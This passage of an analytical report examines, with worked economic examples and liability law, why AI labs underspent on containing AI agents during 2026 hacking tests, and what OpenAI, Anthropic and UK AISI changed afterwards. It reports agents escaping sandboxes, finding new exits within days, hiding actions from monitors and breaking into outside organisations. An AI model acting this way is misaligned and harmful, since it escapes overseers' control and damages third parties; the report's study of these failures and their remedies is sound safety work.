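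Suppose three labs use the same contractor, and there is a 10% chance of a fault that would cost each lab 100. A thorough check costs 9 and always finds the fault. If no other lab checks, a lab can spend 9 to avoid an expected loss of 10. But one check protects all three labs, so a second would add nothing, and each lab would prefer that another pay for the first.

The labs might agree on whose turn it is to check. If they can't, and each decides at random, the stable outcome is for each to check about 5% of the time. At that rate, there is a 90% chance that neither of the other two is checking, so a check is worth 9 on average to the lab that buys it, which equals its price. All three labs then skip the check at once about 85% of the time, even though a single check would save them 30 in total. If the check cost 12, no lab would buy it alone.

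In Kunreuther and Heal's example, one lab's protection makes the other more willing to buy its own. But when one client checks a shared contractor, the others become less willing to pay for a check, so a few careful clients won't set off a chain of imitation and may even make the others less careful. The remedy also differs, because the clients could split the cost of one inspection. Even if the inspection cost 12 rather than 9, each client's share would be far less than the 10 it could expect to save.

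The timing of the discoveries at Irregular fits this account. Irregular told OpenAI about a breach involving an OpenAI model five days after Anthropic had found its own breach, so OpenAI may well have benefited from Anthropic's search. But there is no evidence that any lab skipped its own checks because it was counting on another client. A simpler explanation for the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular is that each thought the other had handled the connection, a mistake a lab could make even if it were its contractor's only client.

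Kunreuther and Heal mention that at the time only El Al, the Israeli airline, screened bags transferred from other airlines. A lab does the equivalent when it tests its contractor's environment before each run. In this case, the lab would only have had to check whether the machines could reach the internet, which takes so little work that free riding is a poor excuse for not doing it. Free riding is a more convincing explanation for skipping expensive work, such as searching a contractor's software for unknown flaws.

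Sharing a contractor can also increase spending on containment. In the earlier worked example, a lab that stood to gain about $9.4 million from containment would refuse to pay $10 million upfront for an isolated cluster. If three such labs split the cost, each would pay about $3.3 million, which is less than it stood to gain. The contractor might also have better security staff than each lab could hire for itself. But a failure in the shared environment can affect every client at once.

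### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop developing and deploying stronger models if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place in time. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, the company came to argue that some of its old commitments made sense only under certain conditions. The new policy tied pausing to Anthropic's lead over its competitors. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

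The change to Anthropic's policy may have been smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, says the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also acknowledges that people could easily have read the old policy as a promise to pause even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

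This is the best direct evidence for the race account, because a lab with a reputation for safety wrote the logic of the race into its own rules. The new policy resembles the public-information case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Other labs' promises gave Anthropic little reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary.

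However, the policy concerns when to stop building stronger models, and a lab can pay for a better sandbox without stopping. Anthropic's caution about pausing therefore doesn't show that rivalry led it to neglect containment. Containment can also be weak without a race, as UK AISI's incident showed.

### Do the pauses refute the race account?

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their riskier work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Amodei then publicly called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government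 intervention could mainly protect the established companies' profits.

The calls are consistent with a race, because a lab that wants everyone to slow down, but doesn't want to slow down alone, has good reason to ask for a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The leaders may also have been sincerely worried, which is also consistent with the models. Their companies' willingness to accept binding limits would be a harder test. Gan points out that the White House accord, signed later that month, doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI.

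The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic show that rivalry doesn't always deter a lab from slowing down alone. This is consistent with the models, which don't imply that a lab will race regardless of the danger. In the interdependent security example, a lab facing an unprotected rival buys protection at a price of 9 once its estimate of its own chance of a breach rises above 11.25%, up from the 10% assumed originally. After July, OpenAI had good reason to raise its estimate by more than that.

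A claim that the payoffs changed needs independent evidence, because otherwise anyone could use it to defend the model against contrary evidence. The July breach provides that support. It exposed how weak OpenAI's containment was, and continuing with the same environment would have been dangerous for OpenAI whatever its rivals were doing.

The pauses were also partial, and OpenAI used some of the time for repairs. A lab that pauses to fix a broken test environment hasn't necessarily become willing to fall behind. It is also unclear how much one lab's pause encouraged the other's, since both had discovered their own breaches within days of each other in July.

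OpenAI and Anthropic both paused only after their models had broken into other organisations. It would be much stronger evidence against the race account if a lab slowed down before it had any incident, at a substantial disadvantage to itself, while its rivals kept going.

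## Why spending waits for an incident

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all spent more on containment after something had gone wrong. The incidents may have given them information that made protection worth buying, or drawn their attention to a risk they had been neglecting.

### The value of waiting to find out

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options*, started from evidence that breaches drive much of firms' security spending. They argued that waiting for a breach can be rational for part of a security budget. A firm can't easily recover money spent on a defence it turns out not to need, but if it postpones the spending, it may first learn whether the threat is real. The firm has to weigh this benefit, the option value of waiting, against the harm it may suffer in the meantime.

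Suppose a lab plans two rounds of testing. Full protection costs 8 and covers both. There is a 30% chance that the AI models being tested can escape. If they can, each unprotected round causes one incident, which the lab notices. The lab can buy protection before the first round, buy it only after an incident, or never buy it.

If the threat isn't real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, which has a probability of 0.3, the lab suffers one loss and then pays 8 for protection, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × (loss + 8). A lab that never buys protection suffers two losses if the threat is real, so its expected cost is 0.3 × 2 × loss.

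| Loss from one incident | Protect at once | Wait for an incident | Never protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the lab's own) | 8 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 40 (everyone's) | 8 | 14.4 | 24 |

The lab does best by waiting to protect itself, but society would be better off if the lab did so at once. Waiting leaves the lab 2.6 better off and society as a whole, including the lab, 6.4 worse off.

A lab minimizes its costs by waiting to invest until after an incident if an incident would cost it between 8 and about 18.7. Below 8, it never invests, because it would rather suffer a second incident than pay for protection. Above about 18.7, it invests at the start to avoid risking even one incident. Waiting doesn't by itself prove that the lab underinvests. If an incident caused a total harm of 10, all of it to the lab, waiting would be best for everyone.

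The example assumes that protection works perfectly, costs the same if bought later and is ready before the second round. It also assumes that a first round without an incident proves there was no threat, and that an incident does no further harm once it is over. Finally, it assumes that the lab cares only about its average cost, not when it pays.

Later work put timing into more general models. *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (Tatsumi and Goto, 2010) extended the Gordon–Loeb model, in which a firm decides only once, to cover when to invest. In *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos et al., 2018), both attacks and improvements in defences arrive at random. The prospect of better defences is another reason to wait. If the price of protection in the example were going to fall from 8 to 5 by the second round, waiting would cost the lab only 4.5.

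### Letting attacks show where to spend

Even a lab that is certain the threat is real may not know where its environment is weak. In each round of the model in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2009), a defender chooses which attacks to protect against. The attacker knows what each attack would cost and uses the cheapest one still open. The defender has only a rough idea of those costs, so it may spend money blocking an attack that nobody would have tried. It learns which gap to close when an attack comes.

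A defender who knows the attacker's costs well does best to block the likely attacks in advance. When the defender is less certain, it can be better to leave some gaps open and react to attacks. The choice also depends on how much earlier spending a later upgrade would waste. Böhme and Moore conclude that low initial spending can be rational even when effective defences exist and the defender can install them on its own.

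The model has been applied to British payment cards. When banks introduced chip-based checks in shops and cash machines, criminals used cloned British cards at foreign machines without these checks. Fraud on purchases made without the physical card also rose much more than banks had forecast. Many banks then began issuing devices that check a PIN for online payments.

Suppose a lab's sandbox has ten possible routes out, each costing 1 to close, and an AI model can use only one of them, but the lab doesn't know which. Closing all ten costs 10. If the lab waits, it has one incident, which costs it 5, and one repair, for a total of 6, so waiting is cheaper. But if the model can use two of the routes, waiting leads to two incidents and two repairs, which cost 12, so closing all ten beforehand is cheaper. The two-route case is closer to what happened in July, because OpenAI's agents found a new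 way out within days of losing the old one.

A lab can also look for its weak points before an incident. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds this possibility to Böhme and Moore's model. It treats secure software engineering, which means finding and removing flaws before anyone exploits them, as an investment that reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs.

In the two-period example, suppose the lab can pay 2 for a rehearsal in which AI models try to escape under conditions where success would do no harm. If the rehearsal shows for certain whether the threat is real, the lab's expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 8, or 4.4, compared with 5.4 for waiting. The lab prefers a rehearsal to waiting as long as the rehearsal costs less than 3, but society would want the lab to pay up to 5.6. A real rehearsal would miss some weaknesses, but having that option makes waiting for an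 accident much harder to defend.

### When waiting stops making sense

A lab can repair its sandbox after an escape, but it can't recall stolen data or delete every copy of a malicious program. Suppose an incident in the first round costs the lab another 10 in the second, whatever protection it has bought by then. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.3 × (20 + 8), or 8.4, so the lab should protect itself at once even if it ignores harm to outsiders. If an incident could kill people or destroy the company, what the lab learned from it would come too late to be worth much.

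Arrow and Fisher (1974) made a similar point about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A developer who can't restore a wild area after building on it has a reason to delay building until more is known. A lab can also delay a dangerous test, so the option value of waiting is a reason to postpone the test as well as the protection. A lab that runs the test but postpones the protection takes the irreversible risk first.

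Waiting also becomes riskier as AI models improve, because testing one model without an incident is little evidence that the next is safe. Suppose that after a first round without an incident, the lab tests a stronger model, which has its own 30% chance of being able to escape and would cost the lab 20 if it did. The expected loss is 6, so the lab still wouldn't pay 8 for protection. But the lab has a 70% chance of reaching this second round, which adds 4.2 to the expected cost of waiting at the start and brings it to 9.6. Buying protection at the start would have been cheaper, provided that it could also contain the stronger model. If each new model needs new defences, early spending is worth less.

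OpenAI wrote that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. Its newer model, built to work for long stretches, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI could have learned little about this behavior from years of experience with the earlier models.

Finally, a lab learns only from incidents it notices. Suppose it notices half of them and loses nothing from the rest. Its expected cost of waiting falls from 5.4 to 3.45, because an unnoticed incident neither causes it a loss nor prompts it to pay for protection. The cost to everyone rises from 14.4 to 19.2, because the lab often enters the second round unprotected, unaware of an incident in the first. A self-interested lab might therefore not look very hard for incidents.

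Labs have missed incidents, in Anthropic's case for up to three months. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its AI models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of that activity may have been trivial, but with so many organisations involved, OpenAI seems to have had many chances to learn before July and missed most of them.

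*Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* reports a simulation of organisations that invest in incident response only when incidents become numerous, severe or costly enough. These organisations invested late and also fell into a self-reinforcing loop that left their managers unaware of the risks. The same could happen in an AI lab, because a lab that detects few incidents has little apparent reason to pay for better detection.

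### Neglect and near misses

A lab may also delay without working out whether delay is worthwhile. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue that it takes effort to find out how likely a rare disaster is, such as a flood or an earthquake. People who assume the chance is tiny may not think finding out is worth the effort, so they ignore insurance that would be a good buy.

People pay more attention to a risk after a disaster, but the effect fades. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) found that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a flood, and that the number of policies then fell steadily to its old level. People in communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with flooded ones also bought more, though the increase was about a third as large.

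Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, can make people less careful. In experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for household evacuations in hurricanes and for deep-water oil drilling.

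Rational waiting and neglect both lead to low spending before an incident and high spending after it, but they differ in other ways.

| Behaviour | If the lab is waiting rationally | If the lab is neglecting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring before an incident | Strong, because waiting pays only if the lab sees failures | Weak |
| Response to a near miss | More protection, since the threat is now known to be real | Little change, or more risk-taking |
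| Response to another lab's incident | Strong if the other lab has similar systems | Weaker than to its own incident |
| Protection years later | Stays unless the threat or the defences change | Fades as people forget |

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it judged the riskiest work. It didn't monitor every run that used tools. This was a considered choice, but it left a serious gap because the hacking tests combined strong models, tools and reduced safeguards.

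OpenAI's response to its near misses looks more like neglect. By late May its agents had reached the internet. If the lab would lose 10 in an incident, as in the two-period example, it should protect itself once it puts the chance of a real threat above about 44%. An actual escape should raise its estimate well above that. Yet OpenAI let a suspicious run continue in June and restarted its hacking tests in July. The earlier escapes had done no obvious harm to outsiders, so staff may have taken them as a sign that the danger was small.

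A less psychological explanation is that a warning may never reach anyone with a budget. The leaders who could have ordered a rebuild didn't know about the agents' message board. Both theories overlook this because they treat a lab as one person who knows everything its staff know.

Other labs' incidents had mixed effects. Anthropic responded well to OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face breach, and began searching its own records two days later. But four days after the same disclosure, UK AISI's agents began acting against real people in a test that still had open internet access. AISI had little time to redesign the test, but it could have postponed it.

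### Studies of spending before and after breaches

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on whether organisations benefit from delaying security investment until a breach. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared investments made before a breach with those made in response to one, using a sample of 2,386 US healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. The law required these organisations to disclose breaches, and detailed data on their security investments were available.

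Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how an organisation's characteristics affect its rate of failure over time. Proactive investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones. They were also more cost-effective once the researchers included the costs of security programmes and breach disclosure. Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, called this a "win-win", because hospitals would spend less on security and protect patients' data better. The effect was stronger at the state level, which suggests that one hospital's investment also benefits others.

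This result is hard to reconcile with the argument that waiting is rational. If breaches showed hospitals where to spend, reactive investments should have been better targeted and prevented more failures for the money. They prevented fewer, which suggests that hospitals learned less from a breach than the argument requires, or bought protection in a hurry.

However, the comparison isn't an experiment. A hospital that invests reactively has already had a breach, so it may have had weaker management or more attackers to begin with. Kwon and Johnson's results also concern breaches of patient records, a familiar threat with fairly well-known remedies. A lab facing a new kind of failure probably has more to learn by waiting.

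How an organisation uses the security technology it buys also matters. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Having more security technology did not directly reduce breaches, and hospitals that adopted it symbolically, without building it into how they worked, benefited less from it. A lab has a strong reason to announce new safeguards after an embarrassing incident, so such announcements are weak evidence that its tests have become safer.

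### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. Safety and alignment research had priority for moving to the new environments.

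On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking ability and began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run and a significant part of its work on Astra were still on hold. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the breach had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, excluding the costs of staff, rebuilding and the delay (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

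OpenAI halted work again after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During the halt, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments. The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and that training resumed on 1 October.

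On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because the behaviour of new AI models is hard to predict.

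Under the guidelines, developers should use the models they are training to attack their own sandboxes, store agents' records so that nobody can alter them, and set up alarms that can automatically pause a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The July breach came from a capability evaluation, so the guidelines apparently wouldn't have applied to it, although the same sandboxes might protect both kinds of work.

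By 18 November, OpenAI had described a system in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. According to ITHome, OpenAI had also built a control that stops research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

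### What Anthropic and UK AISI changed

Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down as OpenAI had, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But it did halt external hacking evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and internal ones briefly, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The company announced on 31 August that the external tests had resumed.

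In the meantime, Anthropic had built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, together they cost $75 million a year, several times the highest estimate for the computing OpenAI used in its investigation. Anthropic also gives up whatever products those engineers would otherwise have built.

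UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its July incident and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests and their environments. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations that week. It described these changes as the first phase of the work.

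UK AISI's pause lasted about two months, longer than the several weeks Anthropic reported. The institute has no product to delay, so pausing may have been easier for it. It may also have had more to rebuild, because its agents' internet access was a deliberate part of the test's design.

### Did the changes last?

The pauses were temporary, so the protections that remained after work resumed are a better measure of the breach's effect. OpenAI was still expanding its protections four months after the breach. By 18 November, the company said it monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use that involved tools, which went beyond its August requirement. It had also cut its training clusters off from the internet.

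This is good evidence that the changes lasted until mid-November, but it comes mainly from OpenAI and doesn't show what happened in December. On 22 October, however, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

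Some changes are easier to reverse than others. A lab that has rebuilt its clusters without internet access would have to do more work to reconnect them. Monitoring uses computing power every day, so a lab can save money by narrowing it, and outsiders might never know. Engineers can quickly return to product work. If labs behave like the homeowners in Gallagher's study, monitoring and staffing are the protections most likely to fade, but four or five months is too short to tell.

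### Underinvestment or new information?

A lab that buys protection after an incident was not necessarily wrong to wait. In the two-period example, the incident raises the chance that the threat is real from 30% to 100%, which clearly justifies buying protection. Whether the lab should have bought it earlier depends on the information it had then. Immediate protection is worthwhile for society if the chance is above about 17%, but it is in the lab's own interest only above 44%, so a rational lab underinvests when the chance is between those figures.

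Several of the changes after July did depend on new information. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on 7 August, and it cited that conclusion and the breach as reasons for slowing down. The flaw in Brotli was also new information. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security hole, but they hadn't released a new version. No reasonable budget would have guaranteed that OpenAI found the flaw before July.

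Other changes needed little new information. OpenAI's cuts to shared services and permanent access were ordinary security practice. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July escape, its new monitors caught the escape early. Some of that success may reflect lessons from the breach, but OpenAI didn't need a breach to decide to monitor a hacking test. Anthropic took about a month to deploy its classifier, so it could probably have built something similar earlier if it had thought to look for unexpected internet access. UK AISI already had the network controls it needed and used them elsewhere.

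These cheaper measures are the best evidence of earlier underinvestment. After its agents escaped in May, OpenAI would probably have served its own interest by buying them, so neither the harm to outsiders nor the value of waiting is enough to explain why it lacked them. The long pauses and the rebuilding of whole clusters are weaker evidence because they cost far more and were partly a response to what labs had just learned about their newest models.

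Outdated judgements seem to have played a large part in the delay. OpenAI wrote most of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to manage dangerous capabilities, in December 2023, and eWeek reports that the company now considers the framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. UK AISI was also relying on a decision it had made about weaker models. A lab that waits rationally keeps reconsidering whether to wait, and a scheduled review before each new generation of models would have prompted it to do so without an incident.

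## Legal liability

Liability makes a lab count harm to outsiders as its own cost. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a lab that had to compensate outsiders in full would raise its spending on containment from $4.3 million to $18 million, the best level for everyone, and no regulator would have to work out that figure. How close real courts come to full compensation depends on which legal rule they apply, what victims can prove and how much the lab can pay.

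### Negligence and strict liability

Liability for accidents in the United States rests mostly on negligence, which makes people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. A well-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were.

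Suppose a lab can run up to five rounds of hacking tests, worth $20 million, $14 million, $10 million, $6 million and $3 million to it, in that order. Without containment, each round has a 10% chance of a breach that does outsiders $100 million of harm and costs the lab nothing. Containment costs $5 million per round and cuts the chance to 2%. This prevents $8 million of expected harm per round, so a court using Hand's test would expect the lab to buy it.

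With no liability, the lab skips containment and runs all five rounds. Under negligence, it buys containment because it would otherwise expect to pay $10 million a round in damages. It owes nothing for breaches that happen despite containment, so each round costs $5 million and the lab runs the four that are worth more than that. Under strict liability, it also buys containment but has to pay for the remaining breaches, which average $2 million a round. Each round now costs $7 million, so the lab drops the fourth.

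| Rule | Containment | Rounds of testing | Expected harm to outsiders | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 5 | $50 million | $3 million |
| Negligence | Yes | 4 | $8 million | $22 million |
| Strict liability | Yes | 3 | $6 million | $23 million |

Negligence and strict liability both make a lab careful, but only strict liability makes it count the risk that remains despite that care when it decides how much to test. Economists distinguish the level of care, here how carefully the lab tests, from the level of activity, here how much it tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) illustrates the distinction with how cautiously people drive and how many miles they drive.

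Strict liability also works better than negligence when a court can't identify every precaution a lab could have taken. Suppose the lab could add a monitor for $1 million a round that cuts the remaining chance of a breach from 2% to 0.5%, preventing $1.5 million of expected harm. The lab would buy the monitor under strict liability, but under negligence it would do so only if it expected a court to learn about the monitor and blame it for going without. Labs know far more about their test environments than judges do, so they could probably skip many such precautions without being held liable.

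### Applying both rules to a test breach

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under strict liability, it would only have to show that OpenAI's agents had harmed it, and OpenAI has publicly acknowledged their role. Under negligence, Hugging Face would also have to identify a reasonable precaution that OpenAI did not take and that would have prevented the harm. OpenAI could answer that it had sandboxes and network controls, and that its agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Hugging Face could point to the shared login, the missing monitors and the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. When OpenAI replayed the incident, the new monitors raised the alarm well before the break-in, which would help Hugging Face's case.

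Negligence looks easier to prove in Irregular's case, since a simple check would have revealed the open connection. Neither rule would have produced damages after UK AISI's incident, because the institute found no resulting harm. Courts do not usually award damages for danger alone, so a careless tester usually pays nothing if no one is harmed.

A negligence claim also depends on information the lab holds. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose the July breach. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring labs to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or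 over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind has three parts. A model must use deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the first two parts. They considered the third the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury.

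They also listed questions that OpenAI's first announcement left open, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether similar incidents had happened before. A court would need answers to much the same questions to judge negligence. OpenAI supplied many of them in August, but a more secretive lab could leave a victim unable to prove fault. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove fault, but they would still have to notice the breach and find out whose model was responsible. Two of Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed theirs.

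### The case for calling advanced AI ultrahazardous

American courts apply strict liability to a few activities called ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. Dynamite can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when the blasting crew does everything right, and nuclear waste stays dangerous despite every precaution. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes adding advanced AI to this category. Porcaro argues that advanced AI also creates a risk that care can't remove because, by the developers' own account, models are rapidly getting better at hacking and their guardrails are bound to be imperfect.

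Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to decipher the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care. Porcaro also thinks stiff financial penalties might do more than voluntary meetings to encourage better safeguards. He suggests the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, which would let a victim collect the full amount from either.

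Porcaro concedes that the argument might fail in court, because judges have traditionally reserved this category for activities that threaten injury or property damage. Financial loss and data theft don't fit that category well. He thinks courts could stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could adopt the rule themselves.

The 2026 incidents only partly support his comparison with dynamite. OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown flaw, which is the kind of risk he describes, but ordinary care would have closed the connection at Irregular. Courts also tend to consider whether an activity is in common use, and millions of people use AI models. Testing a frontier model's hacking skill with its safeguards off is a better candidate for strict liability than advanced AI in general, because few organisations do it and the danger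 is unusual. A legislature would also find it easier to write a rule limited to such tests.

### Why victims may recover little

Causation is hard to prove when a model chooses its own steps. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that an AI system can't be sued because it isn't a legal person, and that its independence makes it hard to tell what the people behind it caused, foresaw or intended. They propose that courts look at how the system operates, using its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care.

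In their central example, a user asks an AI agent for a market report, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material. A test breach is simpler, because the lab itself told the model to hack something and removed the safeguards. Identifying the lab can still be hard, as Transluce found when it examined the attempts to hack a Canadian government archive.

In many negligence cases, American courts also don't award compensation for purely financial losses, meaning those that don't result from an injury or damage to the victim's property. In 2019, for instance, the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses couldn't recover income lost because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face might avoid this limit by arguing that the agents had interfered with its servers, but a customer who only lost business while the site was under repair would have a weaker claim.

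Even a successful claim may be small. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to investigate more than 17,000 actions by the agents. The company could calculate what that work cost, but the loss of private code or customers' trust is much harder to value. Many victims won't sue. If the lab in the numerical example expected to pay for only a third of the harm it caused, containment would save it at most $3.3 million a round, so it wouldn't spend the $5 million.

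Contracts between labs and contractors can weaken the incentive further. A contractor might promise to cover a lab's losses from a faulty test environment, which gives the lab less reason to check it. If the contract caps that promise at $5 million, the contractor has little reason to prevent a $100 million breach. The contract doesn't bind outside victims, but American law doesn't usually hold a client responsible for an independent contractor's negligence. A victim might have to sue the contractor, which may have much less money than the lab. Courts make an exception for especially dangerous work, so Porcaro's classification could stop labs from escaping liability by hiring someone else to run the test.

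### Labs that can't pay in full

A firm is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the full damages a court might order. Such a firm can't lose more than it has, so it ignores any harm beyond that amount and takes too little care (Steven Shavell, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986).

Strict liability can make a poorly funded lab less careful than negligence would. Suppose the lab in the example has only $55 million. Under strict liability, containment reduces its expected payment by $4.4 million a round, less than the $5 million cost of containment. The lab goes without containment and still runs four rounds, with $40 million of expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence, containment frees the lab from the whole $5.5 million it would otherwise expect to pay, so the lab buys it, and the expected harm from four rounds falls to $8 million.

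It is doubtful whether this describes the frontier labs. Trout asked which companies could survive damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they probably didn't have the cash but might have been able to raise it if their investors stayed calm.

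Trout had earlier argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, but was surprised to conclude that other problems, including the race for customers and founders' overconfidence, distort labs' incentives at least as much. Shavell's model assumes that a firm cares only about the money it has now, whereas a lab's leaders would also hate to lose its future profits and their control. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

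Trout works for a company that insures AI, but this finding weakens one of the usual arguments for making labs buy insurance. The company figures date from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since applied to sell shares to the public, which would give it another way to raise money. Inability to pay for a breach on the scale of July's is therefore a poor explanation for why the largest labs underinvest. It better explains underinvestment by small contractors, or in cases where a disaster would do far more than $20 billion of damage.

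### Punitive damages for near misses

The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent disasters so large that no lab could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making labs pay for such risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them. The victim would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages based on how much worse the accident could have been. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition.

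Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that would do $1 trillion more harm than the lab could ever pay for, which is an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose it also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger and leads to a lawsuit. If the court would then award $1 billion in punitive damages, the lab's expected payment before the project begins is $10 million, which matches the risk it imposes on everyone else.

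The award depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $10 billion. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards well above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $2 million of harm, that would limit the award to around $18 million, far short of $1 billion.

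A near miss in Weil's sense must do some harm, because otherwise nobody could sue. UK AISI's incident wouldn't count, though the July breach might. A court would have to decide whether the breach revealed a risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought it was far from events that could cause mass injury, but someone more worried by 700 agents attacking a company together would want a much larger award.

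### Lawsuits and investigations

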